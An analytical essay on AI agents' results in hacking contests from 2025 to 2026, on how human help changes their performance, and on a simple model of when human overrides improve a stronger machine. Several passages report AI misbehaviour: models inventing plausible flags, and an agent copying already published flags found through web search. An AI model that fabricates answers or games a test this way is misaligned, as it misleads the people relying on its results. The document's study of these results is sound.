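The AI Cyber Challenge had no human entrants, but AI agents competed live against human teams in March 2025, in a contest named AI vs. Humans. Palisade Research, which tests what AI systems can do, ran it with Hack The Box, a company that provides hacking exercises. Entrants had 48 hours to solve 20 jeopardy puzzles in cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does). *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that four of the seven agents solved 19 of the 20 puzzles. The best-placed agent, CAI, came 20th.

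CAI placed in the top 5% of the 403 registered teams, but only 158 teams solved anything, and it was in the top 13% of those. The organisers had also chosen puzzles that an agent could solve without contacting another machine. They tried to set the difficulty so that one of Palisade's existing agents would solve about half, and that agent solved 14 in the contest.

Accounts of the contest differ on how many AI teams took part. Petrov and Volkov count six teams and seven agents, because Palisade ran two. Anthropic, which entered Claude, counts eight AI teams in a field of 161 and places Claude 30th overall and fourth among the AI teams. Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) also lists eight, five of which solved 19 puzzles. In Petrov and Volkov's table, 30th place belongs to FCT, the only entry from a leading AI company, so FCT is almost certainly Claude. But the table has only two agents above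 FCT, and Claude's fourth place among the AI teams would require three. If the table is missing an AI team that solved 19 puzzles and placed above 30th, that would explain most of the disagreement.

Nineteen human teams solved all 20 puzzles, and the best agent finished directly behind them. Speed decided the order below those teams. Claude started 32 minutes late because the researcher in charge was moving apartments. Anthropic calculates that without the delay Claude would have come 22nd overall and first among the AI teams. This doesn't quite match Palisade's table, which lists other agents at 20th and 21st, but the delay clearly lowered Claude's rank by several places.

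### The rest of 2025

Anthropic entered Claude in six other contests that year. The table below also includes Cyber Apocalypse, a much larger Hack The Box event that began a week after AI vs. Humans.

| Start, 2025 | Contest | Agent | Puzzles solved | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 February | CCDC western qualifier | Claude | n/a | 10th of 28 |
| 7 March | PicoCTF | Claude | 32 of 41 | 297th of 10,460 |
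| 21 March | Cyber Apocalypse | CAI | 20 of 62 | 859th of 8,129 |
| 28 March | CCDC western regional | Claude | n/a | 6th of 9 |
| 4 April | PlaidCTF | Claude | 0 | n/a |
| 12 April | DEF CON qualifier | Claude | 0 | n/a |
| 24 June | Airbnb's contest for technology companies | Claude | 15 of 30 | 39th of about 180 |

PicoCTF is for high-school students, while PlaidCTF and the DEF CON qualifier are among the hardest contests open to anyone. Claude solved nothing at PlaidCTF, and neither did about 70% of the teams. In the two CCDC events, student teams defend a network against live attackers. Claude's places there probably overstate its ability slightly, because the attackers went easier on it in the qualifier, and in the regional it did not have to protect physical devices such as security cameras.

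CAI's place at Cyber Apocalypse, on the other hand, understates what it could do. Alias Robotics, the company behind CAI, reports in its own paper, *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025), that it stopped the agent in 22nd place after three hours, though the event went on for days.

Several agents started fast and then stalled. At Airbnb's contest, Claude solved 13 puzzles in the first hour, which put it in fourth place, but only two more over the next two days. CAI led the Dragos contest, on industrial control systems, after seven hours but finished sixth of more than 1,200 teams. It ran out of puzzles it could solve with confidence and scored its last points more than three hours before Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues paused it, halfway through the 48-hour contest, though they attribute its drop to the pause.

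CAI joined the 64-day Pointer Overflow contest on day 51 and placed 21st of 635 teams. The paper projects that with about another day it would have reached the maximum score, as the leaders did. That projection assumes a steady pace, but CAI had solved 44 of its 58 puzzles in the first eight and a half hours. It is also unclear how autonomous these runs were, because the paper mentions that people could steer the agent while it worked.

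Palisade next tried OpenAI's GPT-5 on harder events. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *GPT-5 at CTFs*, report that it placed 25th of 368 active teams in the ASIS qualifier, 49th of 474 at CorCTF and 43rd of 518 in the snakeCTF qualifier. The researchers either pasted a puzzle into ChatGPT or used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When an answer from ChatGPT failed, they showed it the error message, which is very little help but still means a person was checking the machine's work.

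In one puzzle, Empties, players received 19 signed messages and the source code of the program that signed them. The program hid a secret key under random noise, but the noise was slightly biased. GPT-5 worked out how to extract 760 readings of every bit of the key, each reading with a 42% chance of being wrong. If the true bit is 1, about 441 of the readings should be 1s, and if it is 0, about 319. The gap is roughly nine times the usual random variation, so counting the 1s is enough to recover the key. GPT-5 solved the puzzle in 35 minutes. Only 32 teams solved it, the fastest in 25 minutes and the median in nearly six hours. The clock started when the puzzle appeared, so the human times include any hours spent asleep or on something else.

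GPT-5 solved ten puzzles across the three events. An average of three or four puzzles per event was enough to outrank 90% of the active teams, because most teams in open online contests solve very few. At ASIS, GPT-5 finished just above the team then ranked seventh in the world and just below the one ranked third. The third-ranked team came 24th, which seems unlikely to reflect its full ability.

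### Full scores in 2026

At BSidesSF, a San Francisco contest with easy and medium puzzles, only the winning team came close to solving everything in 2025. In 2026, according to Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), 16 teams solved everything and at least 25 teams solved each puzzle. Veria Labs placed first among 688 teams. Shapira (2026) notes in *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* that all 16 teams had the same score and Veria Labs won the tie-break on speed.

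In Include Security's account, a player describes giving Claude Code a one-line instruction for each puzzle, watching several copies work at once and occasionally correcting one. This solved almost every puzzle but was not nearly enough to reach the top ten. He reports that those teams had automated the whole process. Their software detected new puzzles, started several agents on each one immediately, and submitted the flag as soon as an agent printed it. Veria Labs ran different models in parallel, with another model passing useful discoveries between them and prompting any that got stuck.

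Even so, the winning entry may have had human help. Claude Code and Codex failed to solve a few puzzles that required searching public information, and people may have solved those.

Agents did less well in harder contests. Include Security wrote in April 2026 that agents could not solve most puzzles at hxp or DEF CON by themselves. Hard puzzles are worth many more points in these contests, so the ones that agents can't solve still decide who wins.

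The best recent result against strong finalists comes from Codegate, in Seoul, in July 2026. The Korea Times' *Mind against machine* (2026) describes how an autonomous agent, developed by the Korean university KAIST and the organisers, looked for flaws and repairs in the final as a special guest. The Japanese team BunkyoWesterns won. The agent came 18th in the general division, and the Korean news site Newsway reported the view that people still had better strategy and judgement on complex problems (유, 2026, *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*). More than 3,300 people had entered and few reached the final, so 18th there is a much stronger result than 18th in an open qualifier. But the agent didn't have to qualify, and it might have been eliminated in an earlier round.

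For 2026, DEF CON chose new organisers for its main contest, the Benevolent Bureau of Birds, a group of students and alumni from the University of British Columbia and Carnegie Mellon who had won the previous four years, according to UBC (2026). The qualifier ran online from 22 to 24 May with open registration, and CTFtime's listing gives no rule on AI. There seems to be no public record of an unassisted agent's placing in the qualifier or the August final. Claude's score of zero in the 2025 qualifier is much too old to indicate how an agent would have placed in 2026.

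The same conference hosted two smaller contests involving AI. In the Car Hacking Village contest, people could work with agents, and a mixed team from the car-security company AUTOCRYPT came first of 83, finishing every challenge in half the available time. In its press release (AUTOCRYPT (2026)), the company credits the combination of agents and expert judgement, but nobody ran the agents without the experts for comparison. AI Village's *HalCTF* was for autonomous agents only. Every agent had to send its requests to the same central model service, so differences in score should come mainly from the software each team built around the model.

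### What raises or lowers an agent's place

The same model can perform very differently depending on its tools. At PicoCTF, Claude progressed most slowly while a researcher was copying puzzles into a chat window. It went much faster when Anthropic gave it a computer running Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with security tools. Shapira cites an experiment on 200 older contest puzzles in which Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, solved 52% on Kali and 42.5% on an ordinary version of Linux.

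Tools can also fail in strange ways. One server in the CCDC regional played an aquarium animation, drawn in text characters, whenever anyone logged in. A person would have ignored it, but the text filled Claude's working memory. Software then summarised the contents for a fresh copy of Claude, and the summary left out that Claude had been trying to log in.

Running several copies of an AI agent at once matters most in easy contests, where speed breaks ties. Anthropic ran several copies of Claude at once in AI vs. Humans and suggests that one copy per puzzle would have been even faster. Each extra copy costs money. In *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* (2026), Michael Debono of the security company OtterSec argues that jeopardy scoreboards increasingly measure how many tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) a team can afford. At BSidesSF, a $100-a-month subscription was just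 enough to solve nearly everything, so money mostly bought speed there.

Published puzzles can make an agent look better than it is, because the answers may be in its training data or online. Shapira describes a study, *CTFusion*, in which agents solved 14.4% of an older public set and 6.3% of the new puzzles in five live contests. The live puzzles may have been harder, but a second test gave stronger evidence of a problem. When the researchers let one agent search the web while it worked on the public set, its score nearly doubled, from 12.6% to 24.1%, and the logs contained 63 cases of the agent copying an already published flag. The live placings in 2025 and 2026 mostly avoid this problem, since the organisers wrote new puzzles.

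Agents still struggle with some kinds of puzzle. Players from the semi-retired team Organizers told Include Security that agents have trouble with the internals of poorly documented software, and even more when the documentation contradicts the code. They also do worse in areas with few published solutions, such as attacks on certain ciphers. Agents will place lower in contests with many puzzles like these.

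### How organisers and players responded

After the DiceCTF qualifier in early 2026, many players concluded that nobody could still place well without letting a language model solve at least some of the puzzles, according to a post on sylvie.fyi by a puzzle writer for another contest, RITSEC. The writer says friends were nearly unanimous about this. Include Security's player, who had come fifth alone in 2025, estimated that he would have come about 75th at BSidesSF in 2026 without a model. These are opinions, but the 16 full scores at BSidesSF make them credible for the easier contests.

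Some organisers separated teams that relied on AI from those that did not. KalmarCTF let teams declare that they made little use of language models and appear on a second scoreboard. That scoreboard had no prizes, so teams had little reason to lie. UMassCTF's organisers created an "Old Fashioned" division because, they said, some teams were using agents reluctantly to avoid falling behind.

RITSEC banned players from showing a chatbot the puzzle files, but let them ask it to explain general ideas. The organisers wrote several puzzles that would take a competent person 20 to 30 minutes and a model almost no time, and made teams that solved them suspiciously fast explain their solutions. Most disqualifications, however, came from invented flags. Models often make up plausible answers when they can't solve a puzzle, and some players submitted these without reading them.

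The organisers disqualified just over 100 of about 800 teams and reversed one decision after about 20 appeals. They had checked only the top of the scoreboard, and the post's author is sure that a full check would have caught many more. Anthropic staff seem to have run one of the banned teams, and Z.ai staff another. Someone at Anthropic acknowledged the complaint and promised safeguards to prevent a repeat.

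LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* went further and banned even automatic code completion. According to EPFL, the Swiss university where LakeCTF takes place, one of the contest's founders was surprised by how much the players liked the ban. Such a rule is easier to enforce when everyone is in the same room. *TISC @ DEF CON Singapore 2026 finals* (2026), a player's report, describes 50 finalists working in one room for six hours in April on five challenges that the organisers had tried hard to make difficult for models. Online, organisers have tried technical measures. In *Chain of Thought F***s everybody*, Apvrille and Cauquil mention one French contest that tried to detect AI software from how it identifies itself to a server, and another that put its server behind a service that blocks AI traffic. They think all the remedies have limitations.

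Other organisers changed the puzzles or the scoring. In March 2026 the student contest iCTF added "agentic challenges", security tasks that involve AI agents, which made up 16 of the 39 puzzles in its high-school division (ACTION Institute, 2026). KalmarCTF and LakeCTF made hard puzzles worth far more than easy ones, so that a single puzzle only people could solve might win the contest. Debono doubts this will keep working as models improve. He prefers puzzles with no fixed maximum score. In one of his, teams had to work out how a shooting game communicated with its server, then write bots to beat the other teams' bots. He admits he does not know how to give web or cryptography puzzles this kind of open-ended scoring.

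Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues recommend switching to attack-defence contests, which they think still favour people. But Debono says those contests already depend too much on disguising patches and automatically copying rivals' attacks, and AI speeds up both.

*CTFs and AI* reports that 80% of respondents to a feedback form for the 2026 edition of Ph0wn, another contest, had no grudge against AI, while 20% raised objections. About 30% just wanted to win, with or without AI. People who had already given up on such contests would not have filled in the form.

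### The missing human baseline

An AI agent's place in a hacking contest used to show roughly how it compared with people, but by 2025 this was already only partly true because some human players were using AI too. Include Security's player remembers seeing ChatGPT on nearly half the screens at BSidesSF that year, and Reworr and colleagues saw at least a quarter of the participants using AI at another event. They also wrote that GPT-5 had outperformed 93% of humans at ASIS, but some of those humans were probably using a language model.

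By 2026, agents were common among the strongest teams. In Hack The Box's Project Nightfall, 17 of the top 25 teams had an agent (Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026)). Against such teams, an unassisted agent can improve and still fall in the rankings, because its opponents combine the same models with their own skill. Its rank then shows how it compares with human-machine teams, not with people alone.

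Separate scoreboards only partly restore the old comparison between agents and human teams. The teams that choose a human-only division may not be typical, and at RITSEC the ban removed most of the strongest ones. Of the 50 top-ranked teams on CTFtime, 36 played, and the organisers disqualified 28 of them. Beating the remaining teams would not have shown much about how an agent compares with the best human players. On-site finals with a ban give a cleaner baseline but involve only a few dozen people.

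Old human results are another possible baseline, but the puzzles behind them are now public, with the answers.

The problem also affects measurements that don't use rankings. Petrov and Volkov estimated from the Cyber Apocalypse data that agents could solve half of the puzzles that took a median participant about an hour. Their method requires data on how long people take without help. CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut WhitePaper*, which examines picoCTF's records, finds that players began solving some puzzles faster and identifies AI as the most plausible main cause. If a puzzle that once took an hour now takes players with AI ten minutes, an agent that solves it gets credit for a ten-minute task, so its measured ability would fall even if the agent had not changed.

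## What does a person add to a hacking machine?

Contests rarely test the same machine with and without a person, because each entrant plays once, in the form its builders chose. A few researchers have made the comparison themselves. The first were the builders of Mechanical Phish, who had used their machine alongside human players at DEF CON in 2016.

### Helpers with no hacking experience

According to *Rise of the HaCRS*, the automatic systems at DEF CON could not easily work out the logic of some programs, so they failed to find inputs that would lead to an unsafe state. When people suggested inputs, the results were surprisingly good, which gave the team the idea for HaCRS, a human-assisted cyber reasoning system. Normally an analyst decides what to do next and uses tools to do it. In HaCRS, Mechanical Phish ran the analysis and, when it got stuck, gave people small jobs called "tasklets".

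Mechanical Phish got stuck because of how its fuzzer searched for inputs. The fuzzer needs a sample input to start from, and without human help that sample was just the word "fuzz". The fuzzer changed it at random to find versions that reached new code, and symbolic execution helped it past individual checks. These methods are a poor fit if, for example, a program contains a text game and the flaw is in code that runs only after the player wins. Random typing almost never wins a game, and getting past one check at a time is not the same as playing well, whereas a person can read the screen and play.

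In each tasklet, a helper tried to use a program in a way that reached new code. The helper saw a short description of the program, logs of earlier sessions, and a list of messages the program could print but had not yet printed. These messages were useful clues to what the program could do. As the helper typed, the system showed how much new code the session had reached. It then passed the session to the fuzzer as a new starting point. Helpers could also see the fuzzer's variations and improve on them.

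The researchers recruited many of the helpers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The system alone found 36 flaws in 85 programs from the Cyber Grand Challenge. With help from non-experts, it found 56, about 55% more.

This comparison is close to ideal because the same system worked on the same programs. But the programs suited the method, since they all communicated through text and their authors had written a summary of each one for the helpers. Language models have since taken over much of the helpers' job. Finalists in the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge used them to write inputs that got a fuzzer past difficult checks, so the helpers of 2017 would probably add much less to one of those systems.

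### The CHESS programme

In April 2018 DARPA announced a similar research programme, Computers and Humans Exploring Software Security (CHESS). DARPA (2018) estimated that finding a single flaw took hundreds or even thousands of hours of largely manual work. According to DARPA's *Computers and Humans Exploring Software Security*, automatic tools could handle only a few types of flaw, such as memory corruption, without people. Most other types depended on the meaning and context of the code, and there were too few expert hackers to look for them all. DARPA therefore wanted systems that could work with people of varying skill. The US defence department's testing office (DOT&E) notes in its *Computers and Humans Exploring Software Security* that this included people with no hacking experience.

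Two of the HaCRS researchers, by then at Arizona State University, were part of a team that won $11.7 million from DARPA for this work. The ASU News article *ASU researchers add human ingenuity to automated security tool* (2019) introduced the project by claiming that the world's top chess player was a centaur. That was already doubtful, since centaurs had scored no better than unassisted engines in the 2017 freestyle event.

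The *ACES Phase 1 Report* covers the test programs evaluators developed for CHESS and the first evaluation results, but its abstract gives no figure for how much people added. *A Look at Resilience Breakdowns of Human assisted Cyber Reasoning Systems*, a set of slides, promises stories of "trials, tribulations, and resilience fails" from the Arizona team's system. Keeping such a system running may itself have been a problem, as it was for the fully automatic finalists in 2016 and 2025.

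### One agent, with and without guidance

The closest recent comparison comes from a university contest run by Tang and colleagues at William & Mary and IBM. Of the 95 competitors, 41 joined the study. The 17 challenges were worth 300, 500 or 1,000 points each, 7,700 in total. Each of the 12 combinations of agent and model had up to three attempts at every challenge.

The agent that did well enough for second place was proprietary and used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its only instruction was to solve the challenge, and it solved 12 of the 17 challenges, for 4,900 points. The paper gives the cost as $96.32 in one place and $95.32 in another, and its average costs for each category add up to roughly the lower figure.

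The agent seems to have spent nearly all of that money on challenges it failed. It could spend up to $18 on each challenge over three attempts. If it spent the full amount on each of the five it failed, those cost $90, and the 12 it solved cost only about $5 in total. A person could therefore have saved most of the money by stopping the agent when it was making no progress, without solving any challenges themselves.

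The agent's developers had also built a "pair hacking" mode, in which a person watches the agent and can step in. At the researchers' request, the developers used it on the five challenges the agent had failed. With a person's help, the agent solved two more, which added 800 points and brought its total to 5,700, more than any human team had. Given the point values, the two new solves must have been an easy challenge and a medium one. The agent still failed two medium challenges and a hard one.

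One of the rescued challenges was a reverse-engineering puzzle, a program with a graphical window that revealed the flag when someone entered the correct password. The agent tried to run the program, but it would not start because the agent's computer had no display. The agent used the rest of its budget trying to fix this.

In the guided run, a person with reverse-engineering experience stepped in three times:

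1. The person told the agent to stop trying to run the program and to study its code instead.
2. The agent needed rockyou.txt, a widely used list of leaked passwords, but a firewall blocked the download. The person supplied the file.
3. Once the decryption method had checked out, the person prompted the agent to look at more of the code. The agent found that the program made thousands of calls to a random-number function. It had to reproduce those calls to get the right flag.

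The third intervention is the best example of human judgement. The agent had understood the decryption but was missing something elsewhere in the program, and the person knew to widen the search. The second intervention required only an ordinary internet connection. The developers could have prevented the first two problems by giving the agent a display and access to common files, which would have helped on later puzzles too.

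Software can also catch some unproductive loops. Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, found that all 18 teams in a beginners' contest built safeguards into their agents, typically strict command formats, loop detection and retry rules. With better engineering, the machine could therefore earn some of the 800 points on its own, even with the same language model.

A live contest would probably not produce the same gain. The developers worked only on challenges that the agent had already failed, so their guidance could not lose any points. Someone supervising all 17 challenges might have interrupted a good approach or steered the agent away from a correct answer. The developers also knew in advance where the agent needed help, whereas a supervisor in a live contest has to notice this while watching several challenges at once.

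The agent also did not get another unguided attempt at the five challenges for comparison. Language models vary from run to run, so a fourth attempt might have solved one of the challenges. Few users would know an agent as well as the people who built it. The result is good evidence that an expert can rescue a stuck agent, but a gain of 800 points is probably close to the best case for this agent on these challenges.

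### Players who held the model back

The contestants in the same event had much less success at guiding AI. They used CTFriend, a chat assistant the researchers had built. Tang and colleagues analysed 2,299 messages from 38 players. Before the contest, 80% of the players in the study expected to work with the AI by trial and error. In practice, the most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge with a short request such as "solve this".

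Players rarely questioned the AI's answers. When it suggested a command or some code, players took a median of 23 seconds to come back with the output, and they rejected fewer than 1% of the suggestions. The person who had written the challenges reviewed some of the logs and thought these players were just passing messages between the AI and the computer, which an autonomous agent can do for itself much faster.

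Players who had solved more security problems with AI before the contest succeeded in 62% of the tasks with a known outcome, compared with 27% for less experienced players. The experienced players gave the assistant more technical detail and often worked through a problem with it in steps. One high-scoring team, for example, pointed out that a server seemed to be delaying its replies on purpose. Novices accounted for 91% of the cases in which the AI's safety rules interfered, including one who had simply asked for a target's social security number.

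As the contest went on, weaker teams also gave the AI larger tasks, while stronger teams gave it smaller ones. The stronger teams first tried giving it whole challenges, which probably earned them the easy points, and later broke the harder challenges into parts.

Prior knowledge of security was not essential. One player who reported no experience in any area of the contest solved several challenges by asking the assistant to explain things, then using its answers to give it new tasks. This player finished second among those with no experience.

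The logs support the researchers' view that poor prompting held the AI back, but the evidence is partly indirect. Players with more AI experience may also have been better at solving puzzles, and a single researcher categorized all the chat logs.

Two differences could explain why the developers helped the AI and the contestants held it back. The developers were experts, while 17 of the 41 contestants had never entered a hacking contest. The developers also let their agent do the work and stepped in occasionally, while the contestants had to pass every command and result to and from the chat assistant by hand. The study cannot separate these explanations, which would require giving the contestants the developers' agent or giving the developers the chat assistant.

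According to the challenge author, inexperienced players got stuck in the same way as the autonomous agents, by repeatedly trying an approach that could not succeed. This observation suggests that expertise matters however the person and the agent work together, because a supervisor who cannot recognise a dead end is unlikely to get an agent out of one.

### Three ways of working in one contest

Xi and colleagues compared chat users, autonomous agents and mixtures of the two in the 2025 edition of a contest for teams using language models. Teams had ten days to solve 16 challenges in the main section. They had to submit chat logs or records of what their agents did, so the organisers could check where each flag came from. Of the 75 teams that registered, 38 took part and 22 solved at least one challenge with a valid submission.

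The paper calls the first group "human-in-the-loop", but the hybrid teams also included people, who stepped in selectively while an agent did much of the work.

| Way of working | Teams | Average solved | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| People using a chat assistant and running the tools | 17 | 2.7 | 1–8 |
| Agent alone | 2 | 5.5 | 5–6 |
| Hybrid | 3 | 7.7 | 5–9 |

The average number of solves rises with the amount of automation, and it is two higher for people working with an agent than for an agent alone. The first average may be slightly too low, since the paper's results for individual challenges imply 3.2, but correcting it would not change the order.

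Only the comparison between hybrids and agents bears on what people add, and it involves just five teams. The three hybrid teams solved nine, nine and five challenges, and the two agent teams solved five and six. Randomly shuffling these scores among the five teams would give the hybrids a result at least this good 30% of the time.

Each team also built its own system and chose how to use it, so a hybrid team could have scored higher because its agent was better. The researchers warn that teams using more automation probably had more security experience and engineering skill. Teams had another reason to use more automation, since the scoring gave up to 25% extra credit for autonomous or customised systems.

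The results varied by category. On the web challenges, the agents working alone made three of six possible solves, while the hybrids made three of nine. On reverse engineering, the agents solved nothing and the hybrids made four of nine possible solves. Tang and colleagues also found that reverse engineering was the only category where people solved a larger share of the challenges than agents did. They put the gap at 10.47 percentage points, but they give the same figure for two other categories, which looks like an error. Still, their guided case was also a reverse-engineering puzzle. The pattern seems reasonable because this work often involves unfamiliar tools and repeated decisions about which part of a program to examine next. The numbers are too small to show how much a person usually helps.

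Human guidance could differ a lot from one run to another in the logs that Xi and colleagues collected. In a puzzle named galaxy, a program scrambled the alphabet in a new way each time it ran. One chat team made the AI answer in a fixed form: a summary, two ranked hypotheses and one exact input to try next, with the output it expected. The team ran each test and reported the result before asking for another. The AI worked out the scrambled letters a few at a time, while the team controlled its method.

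In another puzzle, a person told an agent which two weaknesses to exploit and how to use the server's public key to attack one of them. The agent then carried out the attack. The team submitted this as an autonomous run, and the organisers rejected it. Even as a hybrid result, it would have been misleading if nobody had read the log, because the person had supplied the central idea. A solved challenge receives the same score whether the person made a small correction or provided most of the solution.

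### NeuroGrid

No machines competed alone in NeuroGrid, the largest contest of this kind, though it is often used as evidence for human-machine teams. Hack The Box ran it over 72 hours in November 2025, with 36 challenges in nine areas of security. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* compares the 958 human teams and 120 AI teams that attempted at least one challenge. The AI teams used agents under human oversight.

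About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human teams. Hack The Box also reports that the AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times the human teams'. It calculated this figure by dividing the AI teams' solve rate by the human teams' rate on each of the 36 challenges, then averaging the ratios. This method stops the most popular challenges from dominating the result, but it gives a lot of weight to challenges that few people solved.

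| Challenge | AI teams that solved it | Human teams that solved it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Hard | 10% | 2% | 5 |

The average of the two ratios is 3.25. But if each side had 100 teams, the AI teams would have 70 solves and the human teams 42, a ratio of only 1.7.

The ratio also depends on which teams are counted. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, Hack The Box reports solve rates of 27% for AI teams and 16% for human teams, again a ratio of about 1.7. The 3.2 figure includes the human teams that solved nothing. These were more than half of all human teams, and some may have barely tried.

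Among the top 5% of teams, the ratio was 1.69, down from 3.2. If Hack The Box took the top 5% of each group, the 1.69 figure compares about 48 human teams with six AI teams, so one or two unusually good or bad agents could have changed it noticeably. The drop could also be explained without any special human talent, because strong human teams already solve many of the challenges, which leaves less room for a large ratio.

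The best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32. There were three challenges that no AI team solved. This shows that some people could still solve challenges that the available agents and their supervisors could not, at least within three days. The results are less informative about typical teams, because there were eight times as many human teams and the best of a larger group tends to score higher.

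Hack The Box thinks people kept an advantage in creative work. It describes the strongest AI and human teams as nearly equal in coding and reverse engineering, but the ratios it gives for those categories are 2.09 and 2.17, which would mean that AI teams solved the challenges about twice as often. The ratios by difficulty fit the idea of a limit to what AI can do slightly better. They rose from 2.4 on very easy challenges to 3.89 on medium ones, then fell to 2.97 on hard ones, where AI teams were still well ahead on this measure.

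Sources disagree about how much faster AI teams were, or whether they were faster at all. Hack The Box says AI teams were 1.4 times as fast as human teams across all teams that solved challenges, and about four times as fast in the top 5%. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* agrees about the top teams but reports that AI teams were slightly slower overall. IT Brief New Zealand adds that lower-ranked AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human teams and often got stuck in loops. The sources do agree that the strongest teams gained the most speed. This fits the William & Mary finding that inexperienced players struggled to get agents or chatbots out of a dead end.

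None of these figures measures what the people added to the AI teams. NeuroGrid compared teams using AI with teams that entered as human-only, so it is evidence that AI helps people. Testing Hack The Box's conclusion that human-AI hybrids win at every level of skill would have required a third group, made up of agents with no human oversight. The reported results would be the same whether an agent alone could solve 20 challenges or 32.

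The proprietary agent that scored 4,900 points for Tang and colleagues came from one of NeuroGrid's top-performing teams. It did very well in the university contest without human help, though the challenges were different from NeuroGrid's. A strong result from an AI team at NeuroGrid therefore does not imply that its human members contributed much.

### Project Nightfall

In 2026, Hack The Box let teams register accounts for agents as well as people in Project Nightfall, its annual contest for companies' security teams. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports 93 agent accounts on 54 teams, but only 46 of the accounts were active.

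Of the 25 highest-placed teams, 68% had an agent, compared with 21% of the next 75. Agents may have helped teams reach the top, but strong teams may also have been more likely to bring one, and both could be true. Help Net Security favours the second explanation, writing that the teams with agents were the ones that least needed help. *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box* (Woollacott, 2026) quotes the company's researchers as saying that the findings "do not establish that AI caused teams to perform better".

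The agents' own points don't settle the matter either. Agent accounts made up 2.7% of all accounts and earned 4.6% of the points, so they scored above average. But an account on a leading team would probably do so whoever was using it. The figures may also leave out some of the agents' work, because a player could use an AI to find a flag and then submit it from a personal account.

Other changes are just as hard to interpret. In 2026, fifteen teams solved every challenge, up from two in 2024, and half of all solves came within the first 13.8 hours, down from 26.1. Hack The Box considers AI a leading cause, but notes that the challenges, the competitors and their preparation also changed.

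Hack The Box has a commercial interest in how companies interpret these results. It sells cybersecurity training for people and testing for AI agents, and has more than 800 business customers. The NeuroGrid report urges heads of security to "Stop Hiring Like It's 2025" and recommends training staff in both security and the use of agents. The company's business benefits more if customers conclude that they need both skilled people and AI than if they conclude that either is enough alone. This is no reason to reject the contest data, and the company itself published the caveat about cause and effect. But its claim that neither contest supports removing human oversight is weaker than it sounds, because neither contest tested what happens without oversight.

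## When does a person help a stronger machine?

A person supervising a stronger machine can improve its result only by changing some of its choices. The person helps if the errors these changes fix outweigh the ones they introduce. A simple model shows how this balance shifts as the machine improves.

### A model of overriding

Suppose a machine gets a fraction e of its choices wrong. The person objects to a fraction s of its errors and to a fraction f of its correct choices. Objections that catch an error then make up es of all choices, and mistaken objections make up (1 − e)f. The share of objections that are right is

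share right = es / (es + (1 − e)f)

Suppose a person catches half of the machine's errors (s = 0.5) and wrongly objects to one in 20 of its correct choices (f = 0.05). If the machine errs 10% of the time, 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.045), or 53%, of the person's objections are correct. If it errs 1% of the time, the figure is 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.0495), or 9%.

The next table uses the same invented numbers for 1,000 choices. Each choice has only two options, so overriding an error always gives the right answer.

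| Machine's error rate | Errors fixed | Correct choices spoiled | Objections that are right | Machine's accuracy alone | Team's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 40 | 71% | 80% | 86% |
| 10% | 50 | 45 | 53% | 90% | 90.5% |
| 5% | 25 | 47.5 | 34% | 95% | 92.8% |
| 1% | 5 | 49.5 | 9% | 99% | 94.6% |

The same person, with the same skill, raises the weakest machine's accuracy by 6 points and lowers the strongest machine's by more than 4. A better machine leaves fewer errors to catch and more correct choices to object to by mistake. With these numbers, the person makes the results worse once the machine's error rate drops below f / (s + f), about 9%. To avoid making the results worse with a machine that errs 1% of the time, the person would have to cut mistaken objections from one in 20 correct choices to about one in 200.

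With real people, s and f would change as the machine improves. The errors that a better machine still makes are probably harder to spot, which lowers s. But people may also learn to trust the machine and object less often, which lowers f.

So far a right override has been worth as much as a wrong one costs. More generally, let G be the gain from a right override and L the loss from a wrong one. If p is the share that are right, the average override is worth pG − (1 − p)L. This is positive when

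p > L / (G + L)

When G and L are equal, more than half of the overrides have to be right. A chess position usually has many legal moves, so the person can also replace one bad move with another. Such an override gains nothing, which lowers the average G.

### Overrides in seven medical studies

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) reports the data needed to apply this rule to real decisions. In seven studies, clinicians made a yes-or-no diagnosis, saw an AI's answer, and gave a final one. The last column below uses the paper's counts and treats every final answer that differed from the AI's as an override.

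| Task | Clinicians alone, % right | AI alone, % right | Team, % right | Overrides that were right, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding risk in endoscopy videos | 73 | 83 | 78 | 37 |
| Heart traces | 59 | 70 | 66 | 41 |
| Knee scans | 76 | 80 | 77 | 45 |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78 | 81 | 80 | 48 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83 | 80 | 84 | 60 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79 | 78 | 88 | 69 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77 | 73 | 80 | 74 |

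When there are only two possible answers, the team beats the AI exactly when more than half of the overrides are right. In four of the seven studies, the AI was stronger than the clinicians, and the team did worse than the AI every time. In the other three, the team beat both the AI and the clinicians alone, but the clinicians were already at least slightly better than the AI.

The counts also give real values for s and f. The clinicians judging bleeding risk caught 49% of the AI's errors but also rejected 16% of its correct answers. Those judging colorectal lesions caught fewer errors, 42%, but did much better overall because they rejected only 5.5% of the correct answers. Their AI was wrong 27% of the time. If they had caught errors and rejected correct answers at the same rates with a more accurate AI, they would have made its results worse once its error rate fell below about 12%.

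Campagner and colleagues describe a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But clinicians overrode the AI about as often in the four unsuccessful studies (16–29% of its answers) as in the successful ones (15–28%). The successful studies differed in which answers clinicians chose to override.

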